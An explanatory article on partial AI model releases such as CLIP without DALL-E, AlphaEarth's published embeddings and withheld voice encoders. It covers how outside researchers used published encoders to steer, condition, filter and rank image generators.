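# Partial AI model releases: what outside researchers do with published embeddings when the rest of the model is withheld

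## What a partial release publishes and what it withholds

In a partial release, a developer publishes some parts of an AI system but withholds another part needed for full use. Systems that handle images, satellite data or speech usually combine several models, so a developer can publish one model and withhold the others, or publish only the numbers a model has computed.

In two prominent cases, developers made opposite choices about what to publish. In January 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, together with DALL-E, which makes pictures from text. OpenAI published CLIP and withheld DALL-E. In July 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEarth Foundations, a model that condenses a year of satellite observations of a patch of ground into a short list of numbers. Google published the lists for the world's land surface and withheld the model. CLIP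 also computes such lists, so OpenAI released the kind of model that Google withheld. Neither release let outsiders run the whole system, yet researchers built on both. How much a partial release gives outsiders depends on which part the developer withholds and what the outsiders want to do.

### The parts of a system

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. DALL-E has 12 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them can run the model on their own machines, but the code is not enough without the weights. OneScience's *AlphaEarthFoundations* provides code that follows Google's description of its model, but no trained weights. The code runs on made-up sample data, and without trained weights it cannot yet describe a real field or forest.

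An encoder is a model that turns an image, a text, a sound or a place into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar things get similar lists. CLIP contains two encoders, one for images and one for text. In the default version, each produces 512 numbers, according to Wolfram's model catalogue. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the training task as picking, from 32,768 text snippets, the one that originally accompanied a given image. To do this well, the model has to place an image's embedding closer to the embedding of its own snippet than to those of the others.

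A generator produces new content, and a decoder turns an embedding or a code back into content. The decoder is often one part of the generator. The announcement of 5 January 2021, OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), gives enough detail to follow a single caption, say "a hedgehog wearing a red hat", all the way through:

1. Software splits the caption into tokens, which are word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A caption can have at most 256.
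2. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts 1,024 further tokens one after another. Each of these is one of 8,192 possible codes for a bit of image.
3. The codes fill a grid of 32 by 32, and a decoder turns the grid into a picture. The training images measured 256 by 256 pixels, so one code stands for a patch of roughly 8 by 8.
4. The generator repeats the process until there are 512 candidate pictures.
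5. CLIP's encoders compute an embedding for the caption and one for each candidate. OpenAI displayed the 32 candidates whose embeddings matched the caption best.

DALL-E uses CLIP only at the last step. Its generator does not take CLIP embeddings as input, and CLIP has no decoder to turn 512 numbers back into a picture. Someone with only CLIP could rank pictures but had no obvious way to make them.

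### How to compare two embeddings

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products (the sum is called the dot product), and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, and they point in almost the same direction. Doubling b to (8, 6) leaves the similarity at 0.96, because the dot product and the length of b both double. If b is (−4, 3) instead, the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the vectors are at right angles.

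Real embeddings have more entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Google publishes its satellite vectors already scaled to length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine and the division is unnecessary. To find places that have changed, a user can compare a location's vector for one year with its vector for the next.

The code page of OpenAI's *CLIP* defines a score as the cosine similarity times 100. Its example converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The image in that example is a diagram, and the candidate texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" get 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. These percentages imply that the cosine similarity for "a diagram" is only about 0.055 higher than the one for "a dog", so a small difference in angle can produce a near-certain label. The percentages also depend on which texts the user offers,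 so a text with a high percentage fits the image better than the other texts but may still fit it badly.

### Three ways to divide a system

With CLIP and DALL-E, OpenAI published the encoder and withheld the generator. On the first day, an outsider could use CLIP to score any picture against any sentence, even on a computer without a graphics card, but could not run DALL-E with their own captions on their own hardware. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts DALL-E for generating images from text* pointed readers to a controlled demo on OpenAI's website. The newsletter article *Tell Me a Picture* noted that OpenAI had published a detailed paper on CLIP but that the DALL-E paper was still to come.

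OpenAI published the part of DALL-E that compresses a picture into a grid of 1,024 codes and restores the picture from them. The code page, OpenAI's *DALL-E*, states that the transformer is not included, so outsiders cannot use the release to generate codes from a caption.

AlphaEarth is the main example of a release that publishes embeddings but withholds the encoder. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025), describes a dataset of more than 1.4 trillion embeddings a year, each made up of 64 numbers and covering a 10-by-10-metre square. At release, outsiders could look up the embedding for almost any spot on land in any year from 2017 to 2024, and train a small model on the embeddings to map crops or forests. They could not compute embeddings for their own images, or for any period other than a calendar year.

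The second restriction is that the published results cover only calendar years. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can summarise any span between two chosen dates, but Google ran it on calendar years for the release.

The first restriction affects ordinary search. Stewart, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Earth Embeddings*, give a short program that takes a satellite image, computes its embedding, and searches a worldwide dataset for the most similar place. The program works because the dataset, Earth Index Embeddings, comes from an encoder whose weights are public. With Google's vectors, a search has to start from a location and year already in the dataset. Besides AlphaEarth, Stewart and colleagues list a second global dataset from a proprietary model, Embedded Seamless Data, which has 12 numbers for each 30-metre pixel from 2000 to 2024.

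Several speech models have been released with their generator but without their encoder. The encoder computes an embedding of a voice from a short recording, and the generator uses that embedding to speak text in that voice. On the day of release, an outsider could make the model speak any text, but only in the voices that the developer supplied. The French laboratory Kyutai (2025) withheld the ability to give its text-to-speech model a new voice "to prevent abuse". It offers a collection of ready-made voices, to which people can donate their own. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, cites security for withholding the encoder weights of its speech model MegaTTS 3. It supplies precomputed voice files, and researchers may submit recordings of up to 24 seconds, which it promises to encode after checking them.

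The French company Mistral AI takes a more commercial approach, providing 20 preset voices and directing anyone who wants a custom voice to its own service, according to its model card, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. vLLM's setup guide, also titled *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, reports that the public version stops with an error if a user supplies a recording, because the encoder weights are missing.

Google and the speech developers all withheld an encoder and published some of its output, but with very different consequences. Land is finite, so Google could run its encoder over nearly all of it and publish the result. A farmer's field in Kenya is probably in the dataset already. Nobody can compute an embedding in advance for every voice that someone might want to imitate, so a speech developer who keeps the encoder also controls which voices the model can use. Kyutai and ByteDance give misuse as their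 reason for withholding the encoder. In its DALL-E announcement, OpenAI raises the social effects of generative models and promises to study them, but doesn't connect them to its decision to withhold the model. Google DeepMind explains in its announcement why it published the embeddings but gives no reason for keeping the model.

### Use, reproduction and adaptation

People who ask whether a model is "open" may want different things. Some want to use its outputs in their own work. Others want to reproduce the developer's published results, either by repeating the tests or, more ambitiously, by training the model again from its data. Still others want to adapt the model to data or tasks that the developer did not cover, often by fine-tuning, which means training the weights further on new examples. AlphaEarth is an example of a release that serves some of these aims much better than others.

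Google's licence allows any use of the embeddings, including commercial use, with attribution. Users do not need the satellite images or a large computer. *Earth Embeddings as Products* (Fang, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main attraction of published embeddings, since running an open encoder means preparing raw imagery and paying for graphics processors.

Brown and colleagues published their test suite of 15 evaluations, drawn from 11 open datasets, but outsiders can repeat only some of them with the published vectors. They cannot repeat the test on monthly evapotranspiration, for example, which is the water that soil and plants give off, because the vectors are annual. The paper also evaluates version 2.0 of the model, while the vectors come from version 2.1, for which Google rebuilt the training set and added a source of crop data. Google reports that these changes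 had no notable effect on the test results. An outsider whose scores differ from the paper's cannot run both versions to find out why, because Google has not released the weights of either. Retraining the model would require the whole pipeline. Stewart and colleagues argue that when code, weights or data are proprietary, full reproducibility is impossible and scientists come to depend on opaque company products.

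Users cannot adapt the AlphaEarth model itself. They can instead train a small model that takes the vectors as input, but it cannot recover a detail that the encoder discarded, even if the task depends on it. *OlmoEarth* (2025), which presents a rival satellite model with public weights, could compare the two models with a simple classifier that labels each example according to its nearest neighbours among the embeddings. It could also fine-tune its own model for each task, but not AlphaEarth. The paper treats this as an argument for open models. Its team has an interest in that conclusion, but the obstacle is real. Fang and colleagues add that researchers often treat a fixed set of vectors as if it were the model, which leads to invalid claims about how well the model performs.

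CLIP does better on all three counts, although access to it does not help anyone reproduce DALL-E's pictures. Outsiders can run CLIP, repeat the published tests on the versions that OpenAI has posted, and train it further. OpenAI's model card, *clip vit large patch14*, lists researchers as the intended users and deployed applications as out of scope. When OpenAI tried a simple form of adaptation, fitting a classifier to CLIP's embeddings, accuracy rose by almost 10% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, but did not improve on average across seven other datasets meant to test robustness.

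The speech models are harder to classify. Outsiders with the generator's weights can fine-tune them, and Mistral AI's page lists four fine-tuned versions by other people. But to reproduce a published test of voice imitation, outsiders also need embeddings of the test voices. ByteDance said it would release those for some common benchmarks, so the check would depend on files from the company whose results are being checked.

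### What different kinds of evidence can show

Claims about partial release rest on several kinds of evidence, each with different strengths and limits. A mathematical argument can show why a similarity score is enough to steer a generator, or what a set of embeddings reveals about its source. It applies wherever its assumptions hold, but real systems may violate them. The historical record shows who built what after CLIP appeared, and when, but not what would have happened if OpenAI had also published DALL-E in 2021. Controlled experiments partly fill that gap because a researcher can swap one encoder for another and keep everything else the same, though usually at a smaller scale than a commercial system.

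Evaluations by users test published vectors on tasks that the developer did not choose. Their results vary with the task. Stewart and colleagues find the evidence strongest for mapping land cover and weak where the timing of a change matters. A successful attempt to rebuild a withheld part proves that withholding it did not keep the capability out of reach, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence because it may mean only that nobody with enough money or patience has tried. Inspecting a released product can reveal which published encoder its makers built in, but seldom whether they could have managed without it. Laws and release frameworks define what counts as open for their own purposes, but a policy text alone is no evidence of whether laboratories publish more or less because of it.

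## How a published encoder can be used to generate content

Although CLIP has no decoder, outsiders can use it to help generate pictures in four ways. They can use CLIP's score to steer a generator someone else has published. They can train a decoder that draws pictures from embeddings, along with a prior, which is a model that predicts a plausible image embedding from a caption. They can train a new generator that takes the encoder's output as its instructions. Or they can use the encoder only to choose which captioned pictures to train on or which finished pictures to keep. What CLIP learns in training determines why each method works and what else it requires.

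### How CLIP learns to match pictures with texts

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. They looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term. For each training batch of N = 32,768 pairs, one encoder embeds the images and another embeds the texts, and the program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. This gives an N-by-N table with the N real pairs on its diagonal and more than a billion mismatches elsewhere. Training raises the cosines on the diagonal and lowers the others.

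Write sᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity of image i and text j, divided by a number τ called the temperature. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right text for image i, out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for text i. The loss approaches zero as both probabilities approach 1.

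The temperature, τ, sets how strongly a small difference in cosine affects the probabilities. Suppose a batch has only two pairs, and an image has a cosine of 0.3 with its own text and 0.2 with the other. At τ = 0.07, where training starts, the right text gets a probability of 81%. At τ = 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, it gets 99.995%. Training adjusts τ together with the encoders. The factor of 100 in OpenAI's published scores is 1/τ at that lower limit.

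Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the caption of each image word by word. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words occur in the caption, in any order. Replacing word prediction with matching images to captions made learning another four times more efficient. The same image can have many reasonable captions, and a model that only has to pick the right caption from a list does not have to predict the exact wording or generate the image.

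### Why a good score is not enough to draw

CLIP's loss is a two-way version of one called InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They also worked out what a perfectly trained model would score. Take a text c and N candidate images. One comes from the images that go with c, whose distribution is p(x|c), and the rest come from images in general, with distribution p(x). The probability that candidate i is the match is proportional to

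p(xᵢ|c) × (the product of p(xₗ) over all the other candidates)

Dividing this expression by the product of p(xₗ) over all N candidates changes nothing, because every candidate shares that factor. What remains is p(xᵢ|c)/p(xᵢ). The ideal score therefore satisfies

exp(s) ∝ p(x|c) / p(x)

This ratio is how many times more likely an image is with the caption than without it. For example, if a certain kind of hedgehog photo makes up one in a billion of all images but one in a thousand of those captioned "a hedgehog wearing a red hat", the ratio is a million. A model can learn this ratio without learning either frequency.

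Generating an image x from text c requires p(x|c), which equals p(x) times the ratio p(x|c)/p(x). The missing factor, p(x), describes which arrangements of pixels look like pictures. Van den Oord and colleagues deliberately left it out because modeling every detail of an image takes a lot of computation and uses much of the model's capacity on details unrelated to the text.

Even a perfectly trained CLIP would need a distribution of images from another source. Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, describe CLIP as learning a "tilting" of the separate distributions of images and texts. They prove that, for two kinds of data, two encoders and a cosine can approximate any joint distribution arbitrarily closely, given the separate distributions. The tilting is a density ratio, which CLIP learns only up to a constant factor, according to *Contrastive Predictive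 Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025). Its scores can therefore rank images against a text, but they are not probabilities.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) shows that when a program adjusts an image's pixels directly to raise its CLIP score for a given text, the result can look like noise to a person even though its embedding matches the text's almost perfectly. CLIP trains on real images, so nothing in training corrects its scores for static and other patterns that never occur on the web. It also compresses the 150,528 numbers of a small colour image into 512, so a vast number of images share nearly the same embedding, and most of them are not pictures of anything.

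### CLIP guidance: steering an existing generator

One remedy is to adjust the input of a generator instead of the pixels, since a generator's outputs mostly look like images whatever its input. This division of labour is older than CLIP: *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) combined a generator with a replaceable "condition network" that judged the output. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, used CLIP as the judge. Their generator was VQGAN, a published model that compresses a picture into a grid of vectors from a fixed codebook and restores the picture from the grid. They trained neither model any further. The grid of vectors, called the latent vector z, is the only thing that changes:

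1. CLIP's text encoder embeds the prompt. This happens once.
2. The program starts from an image of random pixels and turns it into a latent vector z.
3. It replaces each vector in the grid with the nearest one in the codebook, and VQGAN's decoder turns the grid into a picture.
4. It takes many random crops of the picture and flips, tilts and recolours them and adds noise.
5. CLIP's image encoder embeds every crop.
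6. The program measures the angle between each crop's embedding and the prompt's, squares it, and averages the squares. The square of the angle is the squared spherical distance.
7. It computes the gradient of this average, which gives the effect that a small change in each number of z would have. The calculation runs backwards through CLIP, the crops and the decoder.
8. An optimiser called Adam moves z in the direction that lowers the average, and the program returns to step 3. Crowson and colleagues ran 400 rounds with a learning rate of 0.15.

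Step 3 makes step 7 difficult because a tiny change in z usually leaves the nearest codebook vector the same, so the true gradient there is zero. A working version of the program on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, avoids this problem by passing the gradient through step 3 as though z had not been replaced.

The distance between a crop's embedding and the prompt's is the square of the angle between them. If their cosine is 0.6, the angle is arccos 0.6 = 0.927 radians and the distance is 0.860. At a cosine of 0.9, the angle is 0.451 and the distance is 0.203. To see how one step lowers the loss, suppose z is a single number equal to the angle θ, starting at 0.927. The loss is θ² and its gradient is 2θ = 1.855, so a plain gradient step with a rate of 0.1 reduces the angle to 0.927 − 0.185 = 0.742. The cosine rises to 0.737 and the loss falls to 0.550. After three such steps,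 the cosine is about 0.89. In practice, z has thousands of numbers, Adam rescales each step, and the cosine between an image and a text is seldom close to 0.9 because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the space.

The Hugging Face program computes half the squared angle, so its loss would be 0.430 and 0.102 for the same two cosines. The best picture is the same either way. The factor matters only when the program adds a second term to the loss, as Crowson and colleagues do:

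Loss = L_CLIP + α × (1/N) Σᵢ Zᵢ²

L_CLIP is the average from step 6, the Zᵢ are the N numbers in the latent vector, and α is a weight that shrinks during the run. The second term penalises large values in z. Without it, patches of unwanted texture tended to remain in the pictures.

The gradient from a single view is very noisy, so the method averages over many cropped and altered views, which cancels much of the noise. This probably also makes it harder for a meaningless pattern to score well, since the pattern would have to survive cropping, tilting and recolouring. Random shifts and rotations reduced clutter and duplicated objects, changes of perspective made the geometry more consistent, and added noise separated the foreground from the background.

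The equation for the ideal score explains why the combination works. In logarithms,

log p(x|c) = log p(x) + log( p(x|c) / p(x) )

CLIP supplies the second term. VQGAN's decoder and the penalty on z are a rough substitute for the first, because VQGAN does not compute how probable a picture is, and the procedure looks for one high-scoring picture instead of drawing a typical one.

The user can also edit an existing photo by starting from it in step 2, and can protect part of it by setting the gradient there to zero. The program combines several prompts by adding their losses. The same approach works with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. CLIP's gradient nudges the picture between steps.

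### Training a decoder and a prior

CLIP guidance repeats its search for every picture. An alternative is to train a model once to turn the encoder's embeddings back into pictures. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). Their system, unCLIP, became the basis of DALL-E 2. They trained a new, larger CLIP for it but kept its weights fixed while training the rest of the system, so an outsider can apply the same method to a published CLIP.

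Let x be an image, y its caption and z the image's CLIP embedding. The aim is to draw images from P(x|y), and unCLIP splits the job in two:

P(x|y) = P(x, z|y) = P(x|z, y) × P(z|y)

The first equality holds because the encoder always gives the same embedding z for the same image x, so the probability of the image and its embedding together is the same as the probability of the image alone. The second is the chain rule of probability, which says that the chance of any two things together equals the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. If the prior gives an image's embedding a probability of 0.4, and the decoder then produces that image with a probability of 0.05, the image's overall probability is 0.02, because it has no other embedding that could add to the total.

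The factor P(z|y) is the prior, and P(x|z, y) is the decoder. To train the decoder, Ramesh and colleagues embedded each training image with CLIP, added noise to the image, and trained a diffusion model to remove the noise with the embedding as a guide. Their decoder has 3.5 billion weights and draws a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which two further models enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024. The better of their two priors is also a diffusion model, but it removes noise from an embedding. It receives a noisy embedding z⁽ᵗ⁾, the noise level t and the caption, and its loss is the squared error of its guess at the clean embedding:

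L_prior = E ‖ f(z⁽ᵗ⁾, t, y) − z ‖²

The decoder can use the caption's own CLIP embedding without the prior, but Ramesh and colleagues found that the pictures, though reasonable, are clearly worse. The decoder learned from image embeddings, and text embeddings lie elsewhere in the space. A caption also has only one text embedding, though it can fit many images that differ in details such as the breed of a dog or the time of day. The prior can produce a different image embedding each time.

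During training, Ramesh and colleagues blanked out the CLIP embedding 10% of the time, so the decoder learned to generate images with and without it. When generating, the decoder makes both predictions and amplifies the difference between them. That difference serves as the term log( p(x|c)/p(x) ), which CLIP's score supplies in CLIP guidance, so a generator trained this way doesn't need CLIP to correct it at each step.

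### What an embedding keeps and loses

A decoder can only restore what the embedding contains. Ramesh and colleagues used principal component analysis to measure how much their CLIP's embeddings contain. This method re-expresses vectors along new axes, ordered by how much the vectors vary along each. The first 319 of the 1,024 components were enough to rebuild the embeddings with an average squared error below 1%. That error is for the rebuilt embeddings, not for images decoded from them, and the result applies to a CLIP trained with SAM, a technique that greatly reduced the number of components in use.

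One version of the prior uses embeddings whose 319 components are each rounded to one of 1,024 levels, which takes 10 bits per component. An embedding then fits in 3,190 bits, or about 400 bytes, compared with 196,608 bytes for an uncompressed colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

They decoded embeddings using only the first 20 components, then 30, 40 and so on up to 320, to see what the 400 bytes describe. The early components determine what kinds of things are in the scene, such as food and perhaps a container, and the later ones specify that these are tomatoes and a bottle. When the same full embedding is decoded several times, any details that differ between the pictures were not in the embedding. In a painting with a clock, the clock and the surreal style stayed the same while minor details varied.

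Asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, unCLIP mixed up the colours more often than a similar OpenAI model that did not use CLIP image embeddings. It also confused relative sizes and misspelled words on signs. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the embedding does not record which property belongs to which object. The likely reason is that a batch of random training captions seldom includes both "a red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube", so training barely penalises an encoder that cannot tell them apart.

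The embedding can also contain information that CLIP's scores don't reflect. When Ramesh and colleagues gave CLIP a photo of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod", it assigned a probability of 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith". The decoder generated images of apples from the same embedding, but never images of an iPod.

Part of the loss comes from using a single vector for the whole picture. Anyone with an encoder's weights can also read the vectors it computes for each small patch. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), Zheng, Ma and colleagues froze several published encoders and trained decoders on these patch vectors. One encoder, DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions, turns a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 patch vectors of 768 numbers each. That makes 196,608 numbers, the same as in the original picture. The decoders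 restored pictures more accurately than the standard compressor used in image generators. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) also found that frozen encoders already contain the fine detail a decoder needs. *un²CLIP* (2025) instead uses an unCLIP generator to train CLIP to capture more visual detail, but the result is no longer the published encoder.

Keeping more detail makes generation harder, because a model still has to produce 196,608 plausible numbers. Zheng and colleagues found that a standard diffusion model failed at this, and they proved why. If each patch vector has n numbers and the model's internal layers have a smaller width, d, the model cannot represent the noise it has to predict. When it trains on just one image, its average loss cannot fall below (n − d)/n. With n = 768 and d = 384, the limit is 0.5, and their model's loss stopped falling at 0.52.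 Once the layers were at least as wide as the patch vectors, the model learned the image.

### Conditioning a new generator on a frozen encoder

The unCLIP decoder takes image embeddings, so a system that starts from a caption needs a prior. If a generator takes the output of CLIP's text encoder instead, it doesn't need a prior, because the encoder produces the generator's input directly from the caption. The survey *Generative Models* (2026) describes this arrangement in Stable Diffusion and Flux, two widely used image generators. At each denoising step, cross-attention computes how relevant each text vector is to each region of the unfinished picture and gives that region a weighted average of the vectors. During training, the generator learns from captioned pictures what kinds of picture go with which text vectors, while the published encoder stays unchanged.

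The equation for the ideal score also explains why an encoder trained for matching is useful here. If the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) depends on the caption only through its embedding e(c), it can be written as g(x, e(c)) for some function g, and then

p(x|c) = p(x) × g(x, e(c))

The caption affects the picture only through e(c), so a generator loses nothing by receiving e(c) instead of the caption. Statisticians call a summary like this a sufficient statistic. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) shows that achieving a small matching loss amounts to finding approximately sufficient summaries. Such a summary can still leave out something a user cares about, as with the coloured cubes.

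Image encoders can do the same job, but the user then needs an image embedding. *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2026) trained generators of church and face images on the 768-number output of a frozen encoder from the DINO family, and took the embeddings for its experiments from a separate set of test pictures. Generating without a source picture would have required another model to produce the embeddings, much like unCLIP's prior.

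*PixelDiT2* (Yu, Xiong et al., 2026) needs no source picture because it applies the encoder to the unfinished picture. At each denoising step, a frozen encoder, DINOv3, computes patch vectors for the current noisy image, which give the generator an estimate of what is forming in each patch. The encoder was trained on clean images, so its output becomes less reliable when the input is mostly noise. A small trained network, which also receives the noise level, corrects for this. Retraining the encoder on noisy images did not work better.

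That design needs the encoder every time someone makes a picture. Yu and colleagues contrast it with an earlier method, REPA, which uses the encoder only during training, to teach the generator to make its internal vectors resemble the encoder's.

### Filtering data and ranking outputs

An encoder can influence generation without being connected to a generator if it is used to filter training data. Most captions on the web describe their pictures badly or not at all, so a filter embeds each picture and its caption and discards the pair if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is too low. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that LAION-2B, a public training set of two billion pairs, was filtered this way with OpenAI's released CLIP. CLIP's scores therefore affect what models trained on the set learn, even if those models contain none of its weights. Its errors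 can affect them too. An encoder that classifies an apple as an iPod because of a paper label will probably also favour pictures with their captions written on them.

An encoder can also rank finished pictures by how closely their embeddings match the caption's. OpenAI did this when it showed the best 32 of DALL-E's 512 candidates. UnCLIP ranks image embeddings before generating a picture. Its prior produces two, and its decoder receives the one closer to the caption's text embedding.

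Ranking works well if the generator sometimes produces a suitable picture. If one candidate in a hundred is suitable, a set of 512 contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.99⁵¹² = 99.4%, and the scorer only has to identify it. If the generator ignores text, an outsider could in principle produce random pictures and choose among them in proportion to p(x|c)/p(x), which would approximate drawing from p(x|c). But if one random picture in a billion shows a hedgehog in a red hat, the outsider would need to generate about a billion pictures to expect one. CLIP guidance avoids this by using the gradient to move towards a suitable picture.

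### What else the outsider needs

| Use of the encoder | Existing generator | Training data | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP guidance | Yes, usually with its weights | None | Hundreds of steps for each picture |
| Decoder and prior | No | Images for the decoder, captioned images for the prior | Training two or more models |
| Conditioning a new generator | No | Images, with captions if text is the input | Training one large model |
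| Filtering | No | A large unfiltered collection | Embedding every pair, then training a generator |
| Ranking | Yes, but its outputs are enough | None | Many candidates for each picture kept |

CLIP guidance and ranking suit people with little money, provided that someone else has published a generator or offers access to one. VQGAN-CLIP ran in less than 11 gigabytes of graphics memory. The unCLIP models have about 5.5 billion weights, excluding CLIP, and Ramesh and colleagues trained them on roughly 250 million images. But once trained, such a generator does not need a new search for each picture.

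The table covers outsiders who have the encoder. An outsider who has only the published vectors cannot use CLIP guidance or rank new pictures, because both require embedding images that did not exist when the developer computed the vectors. The vectors may be enough to train a decoder if the outsider can get the original images.

In each case the encoder supplies a target, either a score for how well a picture fits a description or a vector for the picture to match, and a model of how images look comes from elsewhere. The best evidence that an encoder can supply some of that knowledge itself comes from Fort and Whitaker, who made recognisable pictures with CLIP and no trained generator. They built each picture as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole frame up to 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once to raise the score, with small random shifts and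 added noise. After 100 steps, which took seconds on one graphics processor, they had pictures of volcanoes, city streets and national flags. They conclude that models like CLIP contain a great deal of hidden knowledge about how to generate images.

CLIP clearly contains much of what distinguishes a volcano from a street. But when Fort and Whitaker removed the layers and kept the random alterations, using several CLIP models at once, the pictures lost coherence. The layers act as a simple handmade model of images because they favour broad shapes over fine static, as real photographs do. Other handmade constraints can serve the same purpose. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) describes programs that use CLIP as a "visual judge" while they arrange pen strokes or simple shapes. Outside researchers can therefore add something much smaller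 than a trained generator. However, Fort and Whitaker report that quality varied between runs and prompts, and that some versions of CLIP worked badly for no obvious reason.

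## The release of CLIP without DALL-E and what outsiders built

Between January 2021 and August 2022, people outside OpenAI used CLIP to steer existing generators, rank finished pictures, filter training data and condition a new generator, roughly in that order. The last of these projects, Stable Diffusion, gave the public a capable image generator with published weights. OpenAI's release of CLIP therefore contributed to open image generators, but whether it was necessary depends on what outsiders would have done without it.

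### What OpenAI published, and when

OpenAI published CLIP's code on 5 January 2021 under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, including commercial use. It released the weights of two versions at the same time. ViT-B/32 has 151 million weights and cuts a picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while RN50 uses an older type of network. More versions followed over the next 15 months.

| Date | What OpenAI published |
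|---|---|
| January 2021 | CLIP's code, with the weights of RN50 and ViT-B/32 |
| February 2021 | DALL-E's image autoencoder |
| March 2021 | CLIP RN101 and RN50x4 |
| July 2021 | CLIP RN50x16 and ViT-B/16 |
| January 2022 | CLIP RN50x64 and ViT-L/14 |
| April 2022 | CLIP ViT-L/14 for larger pictures, 336 pixels wide |

OpenAI had its strongest CLIP models long before it published them. When OpenAI announced CLIP, it said the best version had trained for two weeks on 256 graphics processors, which fits ViT-L/14. CLIP was a partial release for the first year, because outsiders could read how accurate the best version was but could run only weaker ones. OpenAI has never published the 400 million training pairs.

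The autoencoder turns a picture into a grid of codes and can turn the codes back into a picture. Using the grid saves memory because the transformer has 64 times fewer positions to predict than it would with single pixels. OpenAI never released the transformer.

### Two model cards and few stated reasons

OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, a short document describing the model's purpose and limits, puts every deployed use out of scope, whether commercial or not. OpenAI advises against even image search in a closed setting unless someone has first tested the model on that task with a fixed list of categories. Surveillance and facial recognition are out of scope however well the model performs.

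OpenAI's stated reason is that CLIP's behaviour depends on the categories a user supplies. In one test described in the announcement, OpenAI gave CLIP labels that included race categories and offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal", and the model put about 32.3% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under into an offensive category. Adding the label "child" reduced the figure to about 8.7%. In a test of celebrity recognition, CLIP named the right person 59.2% of the time from 100 candidates and 43.3% from 1,000, which OpenAI considered uncompetitive with systems already in use.

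All of these concerns are about classifying images. Neither the CLIP announcement nor the model card discusses using CLIP to generate images, though OpenAI credited earlier researchers in its DALL-E announcement the same day for generating images with the help of models trained only to judge them.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Model Card* for the autoencoder, from February 2021, invites other people to train their own generative models with it, even though OpenAI withheld its own generator. The limits it sets are technical. The autoencoder loses too much detail for high-fidelity image processing, and OpenAI does not recommend it as a general image compressor.

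OpenAI's DALL-E announcement gives no reason for withholding the transformer. The 2022 newsletter article *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* reports that OpenAI said it controlled access to DALL-E because people might use it to indulge their worst impulses. That second-hand account came more than a year after the announcement, when DALL-E 2 had appeared, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI thought in January 2021.

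Crowson and colleagues asked for access to the full DALL-E and to GLIDE, a later OpenAI generator, to compare them with their own method, but the developers refused. They complain that outsiders had only the word of OpenAI employees that either model existed or worked as described. They compared their method with smaller public models instead, yet their conclusion says it outperforms DALL-E, which they had never run. Withholding a model prevents outsiders from checking the developer's claims about it and from properly supporting their own claims to have beaten it.

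### The first pictures

ML Berkeley, a student machine learning group at the University of California, published the fullest account of the early months, *Alien Dreams*, in 2021, while the events were still going on. The account draws largely on Twitter posts, so it may miss work that nobody posted there.

By this account, outsiders took about a day to discover that CLIP could guide an image generator. The most prominent were Ryan Murdock, who posted as @advadnoun, and a person who posted as @quasimondo. Early experimenters tried CLIP with several kinds of generator, including autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network learns to make pictures while a second tries to tell them from real ones.

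Within a couple of weeks Murdock released The Big Sleep, a program that joined CLIP to a GAN called BigGAN. BigGAN alone could draw the categories of ImageNet but couldn't follow a written description. With CLIP guiding it, a user could type "the grand canyon in 3d" and get a picture that roughly fitted. ML Berkeley describes the results as weird and abstract, usually coherent as a whole but sometimes senseless. The program's name refers partly to DeepDream, a 2015 technique that changed a picture until it strongly activated chosen parts of an image classifier.

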